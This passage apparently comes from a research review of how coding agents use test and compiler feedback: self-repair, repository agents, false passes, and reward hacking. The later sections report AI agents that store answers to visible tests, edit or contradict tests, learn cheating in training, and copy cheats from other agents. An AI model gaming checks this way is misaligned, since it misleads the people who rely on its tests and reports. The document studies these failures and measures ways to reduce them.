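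Stronger models generally get more out of feedback, though GPT-4o is an exception in both Meta studies. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better when prompted to reason about the problem after a failed attempt. Its score with feedback then rose to 31.5%, compared with 29.0% for fresh attempts with reasoning prompts. Llama 3.1 405B scored 40.1% with feedback and 31.8% with fresh attempts.

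Training made the largest difference. Gehring and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B up to three attempts at each training problem, with test feedback in between, and rewarded it only if the final program passed all the tests. Before this training, the model often returned the same program despite the error message. Afterwards, revising with feedback scored almost ten points higher than blind resampling. When the researchers gave the trained model error messages from an unrelated problem, it repaired far fewer programs, so it was using the content of the messages and not just producing more varied attempts. *MURPHY* (2025) extends this kind of training with a newer method that also pairs failed attempts with their feedback.

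Temperature can bias a comparison toward either repair or resampling. Arimbur ran repair at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so his comparison mixes the effects of feedback and randomness. The figures from both Meta groups in the table are for temperature 0.2, where fresh attempts resemble one another and resampling without feedback helps less. When Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.0, Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.1% with either method.

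Verma and Arimbur also reach opposite conclusions about which method uses fewer tokens. In Verma's experiment, blind resampling used the fewest output tokens at every model size, partly because it stopped as soon as a program passed. Arimbur reports that repair used fewer tokens for all four models he compared. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and resampling used 231,000. But his resampling totals are nearly the same for weak and strong models, which suggests that he drew all five samples even when the first one passed. A tool that can run the tests can stop at the first pass, so the saving from repair is probably overstated.

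The strongest models in these equal-budget comparisons, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024 and are far behind the models in current coding agents. The results for reasoning prompts and for training on feedback suggest that newer models should benefit more from error messages, particularly those trained on similar loops. How much more is hard to guess from these figures. The benefit can't be large on problems as easy as HumanEval's because so few failures are left to fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only six of the 164 problems after repair.

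### Compilers, tests and advice

The value of a message also depends on its source. In *LLMLOOP*, Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write Java solutions to the HumanEval problems, adding one source of feedback at a time. They scored the solutions using separate hidden tests.

| Feedback so far | Average pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.65 |
| Compiler errors | 76.40 |
| Plus the example tests | 79.51 |
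| Plus static analysis | 79.57 |
| Plus tests written by the model | 80.55 |
| Plus tests from a test-generation program | 80.85 |

Compiler errors helped most, though they also came first, when there were more failures left to fix. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, barely changed the score. The tool in this experiment looks for flaws such as unused variables and empty error handlers, and a program can have many of these and still give the right answers. The test-generation program also helped little, because it bases its tests on what the code currently does, so even an incorrect program passes them.

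One run through the whole loop scored higher than the best of ten attempts without it, which reached 76.2%. This is only weak evidence against resampling without feedback, because the default temperature was 0, which gave the ten attempts little chance to differ.

In Python, the compiler catches far fewer mistakes, since many show up only when the program runs. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. GPT-4 solved 46.0% both without feedback and with compiler feedback. Results from some of the tests raised its score to 60.3%, and results from the full set to 70.5%. CodeLlama-7B, a much weaker model, went only from 21.8% to 23.0% with the full set. The experiment had no group that retried without feedback, so it can rank the kinds of feedback but can't show how much of each gain came from retrying.

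More detail about a failure doesn't always help. Zheng and colleagues compared messages ranging from a plain pass or fail to a debugger's record of the program's intermediate values. More detailed messages made a model's successive programs more alike, and simpler ones gave the best results for most models. A detailed message suits a program with a small bug, but on hard problems it can keep the model working on an approach it should abandon.

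The biggest gains came from written advice. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o play an expert reviewer, GPT-4 solved 89.7% of the problems without seeing any test results. CodeLlama-7B solved 61.7% with expert advice alone, but only 55.2% when it also received the full test results. The simulated expert had an unusual advantage because it could compare each program with a correct solution. When GPT-4o instead played a novice who mostly restated the errors, adding its feedback to the full test results raised GPT-4's score only from 70.5% to 72.5%.

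Olausson and colleagues had 16 human programmers explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs using either the programmers' explanations or its own. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. GPT-4's explanations were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. On the hardest problems, taken from programming competitions, the programmers' explanations raised the success rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

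## What running code adds when the task is a whole repository

A HumanEval problem fits in one prompt, and its tests finish almost instantly. A repository's code doesn't all fit in the prompt at once, its tests may need a database or an old version of Python, and often no test for the bug exists yet, so an agent must do a lot of work before an error message can help it.

### From the issue to a tested patch

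First, the agent has to find the relevant code. Many agents do this with shell commands such as `grep`, which lists every line containing a given piece of text. Others query a search tool that returns matching snippets. *RepoNav* (2026) points out that shell output leaves the agent to work out how the project fits together, and that a flat list of snippets gives it little help in deciding where to look next.

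Running the code requires an environment with the right language version and every library the project depends on. The setup agent in *daVinci-Env* (2026) starts with the README, contributor guide, dependency lists and automated testing scripts. It looks further only if a later step reports that something is missing. Benchmarks usually come with a prebuilt environment, but companies have to maintain their own for each repository and release. Lin and colleagues describe this as one of the less visible burdens of running code.

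The agent can then reproduce the bug by writing a test that fails because of it. For the username bug, the agent could run the test with "alice" plus a line break before editing anything. But as *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a test that fails on the old code may not be failing for the reason given in the issue. For example, a test with a missing import will fail however good the patch is.

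After the edit, the agent reruns the reproduction test, along with existing tests that might reveal a regression. It may have to choose only some of the existing tests, since a full suite can take hours. The system in *PatchPilot* (2025) runs both kinds of test on several candidate patches and ranks the patches by the tests they pass.

### Finding the right file but not all the lines

A resolve rate doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the search for code separately, on 848 issues from 203 repositories. The repositories averaged 759 files and about 180,000 lines, not counting tests.

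The researchers identified the lines that mattered by collecting at least two successful repairs of each issue by strong models and keeping the lines that every run had read. A model added a few passages that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. These core lines averaged 1,578 per issue. Each search method then had to name the five most relevant passages. On 150 of the issues, a separate agent tried to write a fix using only those passages.

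| Search method | Core files found (%) | Core lines covered (%) | Issues fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 7.9 | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Code | 66.7 | 15.4 | 48.0 |
| Codex | 64.9 | 19.4 | 50.3 |
| CoSIL | 54.4 | 78.8 | 59.3 |
| The core passages themselves | 92.3 | 95.3 | 59.7 |

Keyword search did badly because the words in a bug report often turn up in the wrong places. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes an issue about a "RuntimeWarning on Overflow", whose terms were far more common in the project's templates and documentation than in its source code. Agents, which can follow up one search with another, usually reached the right files, but the general-purpose ones covered only 14% to 19% of the core lines. CoSIL, a research system that follows the connections between pieces of code, covered far more.

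The low coverage is less serious than it looks, because an agent can keep reading after its first five passages, and the core includes everything that all the successful runs read, whether or not they needed it. Claude Code's passages covered 15% of the core lines but led to about four-fifths as many fixes as the full core did.

Missing code still does more harm than extra code. When Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the core, fixes for the easier issues were rare with half of it visible but much more common with three-quarters visible. Adding irrelevant code at that point made little difference. Extra context helped much less on the harder issues.

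Searching this way uses a lot of tokens, but a cheaper model can do much of it. In *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, Al Awad (2026) found that cheaper models kept 78% to 94% of the best model's score for putting a correct file in the top three, while using 84% to 95% fewer tokens.

### A pipeline that never revises

In 2024, most new repair systems let the model choose its own next step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether that was necessary. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on an issue, and one wrong turn could mislead it for the rest of the run. Their system used a fixed sequence instead:

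1. The model sees the repository's file names and picks suspicious files, and a text-similarity search adds others.
2. It sees the names of the classes and functions in those files and picks some to read in full, then narrows them down to the places to edit.
3. It writes several candidate patches.
4. It writes several reproduction tests, and the system picks one that fails on the original code.
5. The system runs that test and the project's existing tests on every candidate, and submits the patch that ranks highest.

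Agentless runs code only to choose between finished patches. The model can't see why a patch failed or go back to look for a different file. An open-ended agent can do both, but it can also skip steps. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that Agentless and two other systems with fixed workflows wrote a reproduction test for every task, while open-ended agents sometimes wrote a patch without writing a test first.

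Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of mostly bug fixes, for about $0.70 each. That 32% was the best result of any open-source system at the time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) later used a simplified version of the approach to train and test a newer model.

Agentless removed both the model's freedom to choose its next step and its chance to revise after a test, so the result doesn't settle how much running code helps an agent. Lin and colleagues kept the agent and removed only its ability to run code.

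### Taking away the test runs

In 7,745 public logs of SWE-bench attempts by four harnesses and 12 models, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 18.7 runs, while Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0. About 58% of the runs passed, and runs late in an attempt passed more often than early ones. This is partly to be expected when agents reproduce a bug before fixing it, because a good reproduction test should fail until the bug is fixed.

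The experiment tested three agents on the first 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex ran GPT-5.2, and OpenCode ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model. Each agent tried each task once under five sets of rules, for 3,000 attempts in total. Under the strictest rules, the prompt banned test runs and the project's dependencies were missing, though the agent could still search, read and edit files. Under the loosest, it could run whatever it liked. The other three sets limited the agent to one test run, limited it to three, or only reminded it that running code has a cost. The table gives the resolve rates in percent.

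| Agent and task set | Ban | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, the ban lowered the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points compared with no limit, and none of the differences was statistically significant. It cut Claude Code's token use by 56% on Lite and 62% on Verified, and the average time per task from 17 minutes to 9 on Lite and from 21 minutes to 10 on Verified. Codex's token use fell by only 13.5% on Lite and about 1% on Verified.

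Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times, compared with about five times when it had no limit. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with Claude Code's test commands blocked in the harness. Claude Code resolved 63% of them, compared with 67% without limits.

The agents ran far more tests than their budgets allowed. Claude Code averaged more than six test runs when told it could make only one. OpenCode averaged 11 to 13, about as many as it made with no limit, so its better scores under that budget can't come from running fewer tests. But it did submit a patch for 150 of the 200 tasks, compared with 106 when it had no limit. Lin and colleagues think test output had been taking up too much of the small model's limited context, but the wording of the prompt may also have led it to finish more often.

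### Why the ban cost so little

In this experiment, running code seldom helped an agent find the bug or correct a bad patch. On the tasks that the commercial agents solved both with and without test runs, they edited a correct file at least 95% of the time in both conditions. Claude Code ran code before its first edit in 55% of these successes, but only about half of those runs gave a clue to the bug's location. The rest mostly reported environment errors or printed nothing useful. Codex ran code before editing in only 6% of its successes.

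In 54% to 66% of their attempts, the commercial agents made a single edit and never changed it, whether or not they could run code. When that edit was correct, running tests could only confirm it.

When the edit was wrong, the agent's tests usually failed to show it. Among the tasks that failed under both rules, Claude Code ran tests after editing on 80, and at least one run passed on 65 of them (81%). Codex ran tests after editing on 52, and at least one run passed on all of them. These counts are generous because they include tasks where the only passing run was of an old test unrelated to the bug. Still, they fit the username example, where testing only one class would have missed half the bug. An agent that misunderstands the issue will probably write a test that repeats the mistake.

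Across the three agents, 29 task outcomes changed from failure to success when the agent could run code, and 24 changed from success to failure. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since each agent tried each task only once under each rule.

### How far the result carries

The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from running code. In 400 paired attempts, the two commercial agents solved 21 tasks only when they had unlimited test runs and 16 only when they did not. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 2 points worse to 4 points better. A gain of 4 points would be worth having, and Claude Code showed a gain of that size on Verified when the harness enforced the ban.

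The models may also have seen the repositories in training. Lin and colleagues looked for signs of memorised fixes by comparing the patches written under the two rules. Only 24% of Claude Code's pairs and 1% of Codex's were identical. They also note that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's issues and fixes come from older public projects, so the model could still have seen them.

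A model can also have memorised where code is in a repository without having memorised the fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified while keeping the programs' behaviour the same. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and more than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the repository and locating the code. Familiarity could therefore explain some of the 95% accuracy in finding files without running code. A crash report that names the faulty file may be more useful in a company's private code than in these public repositories.

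Most of the tasks were small, too. The official fix changed a single block of lines in 62 of the 100 Verified tasks, and four or more blocks in only 13. Of those 13, Claude Code solved six without running code and three with it. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that test runs help more on complicated bugs, but a difference of three tasks is too small to support that conclusion. SWE-bench Pro would be a better test, since its tasks average 107 changed lines across 4.1 files, according to *A^2Agent* (2026).

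Banning test runs during a task doesn't remove what a model learned from test runs in training. A model trained on test feedback, like the one in Gehring and colleagues' experiment, may need fewer test runs later because it has become better at writing code that passes. Banning them shows only what one more run adds to a trained model, which is a narrower question than whether models need to run code at all.

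### When the failing test is the task

Meta's repair agent gained far more from running tests. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent, which was built on Meta's Llama models to fix tests that had started failing in the company's own code. It starts with the failing test's error message and the function calls that led to the failure, and it can search, read and edit files. The researchers tested it on 123 real failures in 15 programming languages, varying the feedback it received after each edit.

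| Feedback after an edit | Solved in one run (%) | Solved in at least one of five runs (%) | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 46.3 | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1 | 49.0 | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9 | 61.0 | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3 | 58.5 | 11.8 |

The agent solved about seven more failures with static analysis than with no feedback, and about 19 more with test results. With both, it solved only two fewer than with test results alone, and the rate of errors that interrupted its runs fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. Meta chose the combination for everyday use.

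Trying again without feedback also helped. Five such runs resolved slightly more failures than one run with test results, but they took nearly three times as many steps. Feedback did better here than in most comparisons on short programs, where resampling without it often did as well for the same number of attempts.

Meta's result probably differs from Lin and colleagues' mainly because Meta's agent could run the same tests that decided whether it had succeeded, so a pass meant it had met the goal. On SWE-bench, the agent has to guess what the hidden tests will check. The Llama models were also weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, so more of their first attempts needed correcting.

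Meta's engineers didn't accept most of the fixes that passed the test. Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes. Each had passed the original test, a check by a second language model and Meta's automatic build and test system. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

Many of the others weren't bad patches. The researchers sorted 100 comments from engineers, and 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only occasionally. Another 19 described fixes that were partly right and gave the engineer a useful start. But 11 concerned changes that made sense for the test but not for the live system, such as removing a setting that a running program still used. In six more, engineers said the agent had changed the wrong code, for example by editing the program when the mistake was in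 the test.

### Work that needs a running program

Some tasks are hard to do by reading code alone. Lin and colleagues mention making a program faster and finding certain security flaws as likely exceptions to their result, though they tested neither. To speed up a program, a programmer has to measure where the time goes, then measure again to see whether the change helped. Repairing a broken build is similar, because the cause may be a library version on one machine that doesn't appear in the source code. Running code should also help with long features, because the agent may otherwise build a great deal on top of a broken early part before anyone notices.

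In other tasks, the agent has to produce a program's output rather than change a program. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) covers 93 of these, such as processing data or solving numerical problems, and 100 repository tasks from SWE-bench. The agents could run code in every setup, but their tools varied. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) had their usual tools, a shell and no editing tools, or only execute_code, which runs Python or shell commands in a session that stays open. With only that tool, the agent has to search, edit and test by writing small scripts.

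The choice of tools barely affected success. Pass rates with execute_code and with the cheaper of the other two options differed by at most 2.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Tool choice mattered more for older models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a model solved 10.7 points more of SWE-bench with SWE-agent's specially designed commands than with a plain shell. The choice of edit format also mattered more for older models.

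Cost did depend on the tools. With execute_code, Claude Code cost 24.6% less on the computing tasks and Codex cost 19.9% less on the repository tasks. Codex was restricted only by an instruction in the prompt, though it rarely used its editing tool afterwards. Codex cost less because it combined several lookups in one script and printed less. Its longest outputs shrank from about 40,000 characters to 17,000, which left less text for the model to read on later turns.

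Claude Code showed the opposite pattern on the repository tasks. Its output grew by 40%, partly because it had to write a script for every edit. Its average cost rose by 14%, although this could be due to chance. The increase was only 4% on the tasks it solved with all three sets of tools, and most of the extra money was spent on attempts that were failing anyway.

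## When the code satisfies the tests but not the request

An edit loop usually stops when its check passes, so if the check accepts a wrong patch, the tool stops looking for a correct one. The earlier formula for repeated attempts relies on tests never accepting a wrong patch, but real tests do, including those that agents write or choose themselves. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, most of the failed patches that the commercial agents tested had passed at least one test the agent wrote or chose.

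### How false passes build up

Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes the check. Suppose that every right attempt passes. An attempt then passes with probability p + (1 − p)f, and the share of accepted patches that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Take p = 0.3 and f = 0.2. A single attempt is right 30% of the time and a false pass 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2). The check rejects the other 56%. If the loop tries again after each rejection, the results are:

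| Attempts allowed | Right patch (%) | False pass (%) | No patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 56 |
| 5 | 64 | 30 | 6 |
| Unlimited | 68 | 32 | 0 |

The extra attempts more than double both the number of right patches and the number of false passes. Of the patches the loop delivers, 68% are right, however many attempts it makes. That share falls steeply on harder tasks. With p = 0.05, only about 21% of accepted patches are right, even though the tests still catch four out of five wrong attempts.

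Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general form. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of delivering a right patch within N attempts is

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches a/s and never exceeds it. The formula also holds when the checks reject some correct patches, because those patches don't count towards a.

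Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, with the same p and f each time, and they apply to one task or to many equally hard ones. When difficulty varies, patches accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose again that p is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, with f = 0.2 throughout. About 17% of the patches accepted on the first attempt are wrong. Most of the easy tasks are finished by the second attempt, so the share of newly accepted patches that are wrong rises to 48%, and then to 62% on the third.

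Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They had models answer each HumanEval problem at least 200 times, then ran the programs that passed the original tests against a much larger set of hidden tests. The share of these programs that failed the hidden tests rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and false passes were more common on the hard ones.

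They then gave one point for each correct program and subtracted points for each false pass, without counting computing time. With a four-point penalty for a false pass, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong, and that some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried. Iyengar's f is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval, f was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With those values of f, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right,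 compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them, probably because its wrong programs are often nearly right.

A stricter check may also reject correct patches, which can make results worse. Iyengar examined a model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified by reading them. When the agent had only one attempt per task, discarding patches that the model rated below 0.5 lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of those patches were correct and the agent couldn't try again.

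Independence also fails in self-repair, where each version may fit the failing tests more closely without doing more of what was requested. A value of f measured on first attempts may therefore be too low for the final patch.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

An agent that misreads an issue can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes for its patch. In an experiment on 449 repository tasks, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) found that 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed model-generated tests, but 50 of those (22%) failed the held-out evaluation. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. The models had not yet revised these patches to fit the generated tests. Once an agent has used a test to revise its patch, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch works.

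A useful safeguard is to require that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), filtering patches through such tests substantially raises the share that are right, but a test can meet this requirement and still cover only one form of the bug, as a test of just one username validator would. A test can also expect the wrong behaviour, which *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes can send the repair in the wrong direction.

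Writing more tests doesn't necessarily help. *SWE Atlas* (2026) scored agents' tests partly by whether they caught deliberately broken versions of the code. The stronger models wrote fewer tests but aimed them more precisely at the gaps.

### Small tests for large programs

A person can read a one-line patch and see whether the tests cover it, but for a new program of 20,000 lines, the test results may be all that anyone looks at. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far those results can mislead. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel, and the sample solutions run from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

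Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out tests combine those features, as real use would, for instance by joining two tables and then grouping the result. The specification already requires the combinations to work, and the sample solution passes both sets. The researchers subtract one pass rate from the other:

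Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

A program that passes every visible test and 35% of the held-out tests has a gap of 65 percentage points.

Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several models, passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap varied widely and tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the sample solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). Program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Still, the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

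Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost as high. A team that switches to a cheaper model might therefore see no change in its test results while the software gets worse. Even the strongest models had some gap.

In these experiments, a separate program ran the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to build on. One strategy always continued from the latest version. A second also worked in a single line but kept the version with the best visible score. A third, called AIDE, explored several branches. None was reliably safer. Claude Code's gap was between about 43 and 48 points with all three. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Running the search longer didn't close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse.

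Searching for a higher-scoring program can produce a worse one. In one run, the task was to write a C compiler. Codex first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later it wrote a 2,900-line program that contained no compiler and instead recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

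Zhao and colleagues tried to close the gap by also showing the agent tests of combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. An agent can use better tests to find what is missing, but it must still be able to build the missing parts.

### Telling mistakes from cheating

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", a name that suggests the agent gamed the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, object to this kind of inference. A program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because it contains an ordinary mistake or doesn't generalise beyond the tested cases.

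A program can score lower on tests that combine features than on single-feature tests even if it wasn't written to game them. Suppose it handles any one feature correctly 90% of the time, and mistakes in different features are independent. It will pass about 90% of the single-feature tests but only about 73% of the tests that combine three features (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), a gap of 17 points.

The specification requires the features to work in combination, so these failures are real, but that doesn't explain why they happen. When Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed to work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests for this reason. The gap between visible and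 held-out results is therefore a good measure of how much the visible results overstate a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

A false pass can have at least three causes:

- **Weak tests** miss a mistake that the model would have made anyway. The database program might crash on an empty table, for example, because nobody thought to test one.
- **Overfitting** happens when repeated revision fits the code to the visible tests and not to the wider request. The code may contain an honest attempt at every feature and still work only in the tested combinations.
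- **Cheating** means defeating the check itself, for example by storing the answers to known tests or changing the tests. The evidence is in the code, so it isn't necessary to know what the model "intended".

A failed hidden test does not prove that a model cheated. Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment that separates cheating from ordinary failure exactly. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle. If the answer passes the check the model can edit but fails the separate one, the model has tampered with at least one of the two files.

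Khalifa and colleagues had no such certainty with ordinary programming problems, so they used a second model to look for code that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Its labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human readers. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, counting a program as a cheat only if it contained a known exploit, passed the ordinary check and failed a second check that blocked the exploit.

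### How training can teach a model to cheat

A training loop that rewards passing tests has the same weakness as a coding loop that stops when the tests pass. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to the number puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the check, a common way to prepare training data. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats, even though they had not prompted o4-mini to cheat.

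The researchers trained smaller models on these examples, then trained them further with a reward for passing the check. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat within about 100 steps, and in the final tests they cheated in more than 96% of their answers. Neither model had learned to cheat when trained with the reward but without the contaminated examples. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after training on them.

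The habit also carried over to HumanEval. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share showing signs of cheating rose from 4% before training to 41% after. The models had learned to interfere with the check in the puzzle, but on HumanEval they mostly copied test answers into their code. The experiment used small models in a simple setting, so it shows how a few bad examples can matter, but not how often this happens at companies that train large models.

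### Tasks with no honest way to pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating without having to interpret the code. They changed tests to contradict the written request. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the changed test might require 3. They told the models to put the request first and not to modify the tests, so any program that passes must have broken the instructions. The benchmark contains 103 short problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with two kinds of changed test.

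GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the short problems with the same kind of error. It passed 54% of the repository tasks in which the tests contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly changed the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

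Allowing several submissions, with feedback between them, raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on normal SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on tasks with contradictory tests. An agent that has failed several times has already tried some of the honest solutions.

These models are now more than a year old. The web page *Reward Hacking*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives newer figures. On a set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% with the prompt. These rates aren't comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues because the problems differ.

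Impossible-task benchmarks show what a model does when a test is wrong and the model can't both pass it and do as asked. They don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where an honest solution usually exists. Faulty tests do occur in real projects, though, and OpenAI found some even in SWE-bench Verified.

Many checks are easy to defeat, whether or not they are faulty. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models told to look for shortcuts found ways to pass 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead plants known loopholes in such tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

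### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run several agents on the same project, where each can read the others' code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one of them cheats. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using short problems from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, each with one incorrect visible test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task properly. Most experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

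Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions that showed whether each had passed the visible tests. When the record included a cheat that had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the reason seems to be that agents treat acceptance as permission. The team instructions included the statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that statement, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. The agents may also have learned from the record how to pass the faulty test, since most of them copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172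 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours and the submissions had no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents had posted no warnings, 30% of the others were cheating after three more rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

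The habit did not always carry over to later problems. Agents that moved on to a second problem in the same conversation cheated there 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, and 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the OpenAI models he tested cheated more after seeing one. But Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with other models and another kind of cheat. They trained small open models until those models cheated, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples. Given ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini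 3.1 Pro in 77%, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Models copied the exploit that resembled ordinary test setup much more readily than one that looked out of place in a solution. A model's behavior with one kind of cheat is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior with another.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and every task had a faulty test that no program could pass without cheating. His results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it starts in real projects.

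### Remedies that researchers have measured

The table shows how much several remedies reduced cheating. The figures are percentages and can be compared only within a row. "Repository tasks" are the ones with contradictory tests.

| Remedy | Study | Model and setting | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop if a test contradicts the request | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, short problems | 92 | 1 |
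| The same, in a version for repositories | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, repository tasks | 66 | 54 |
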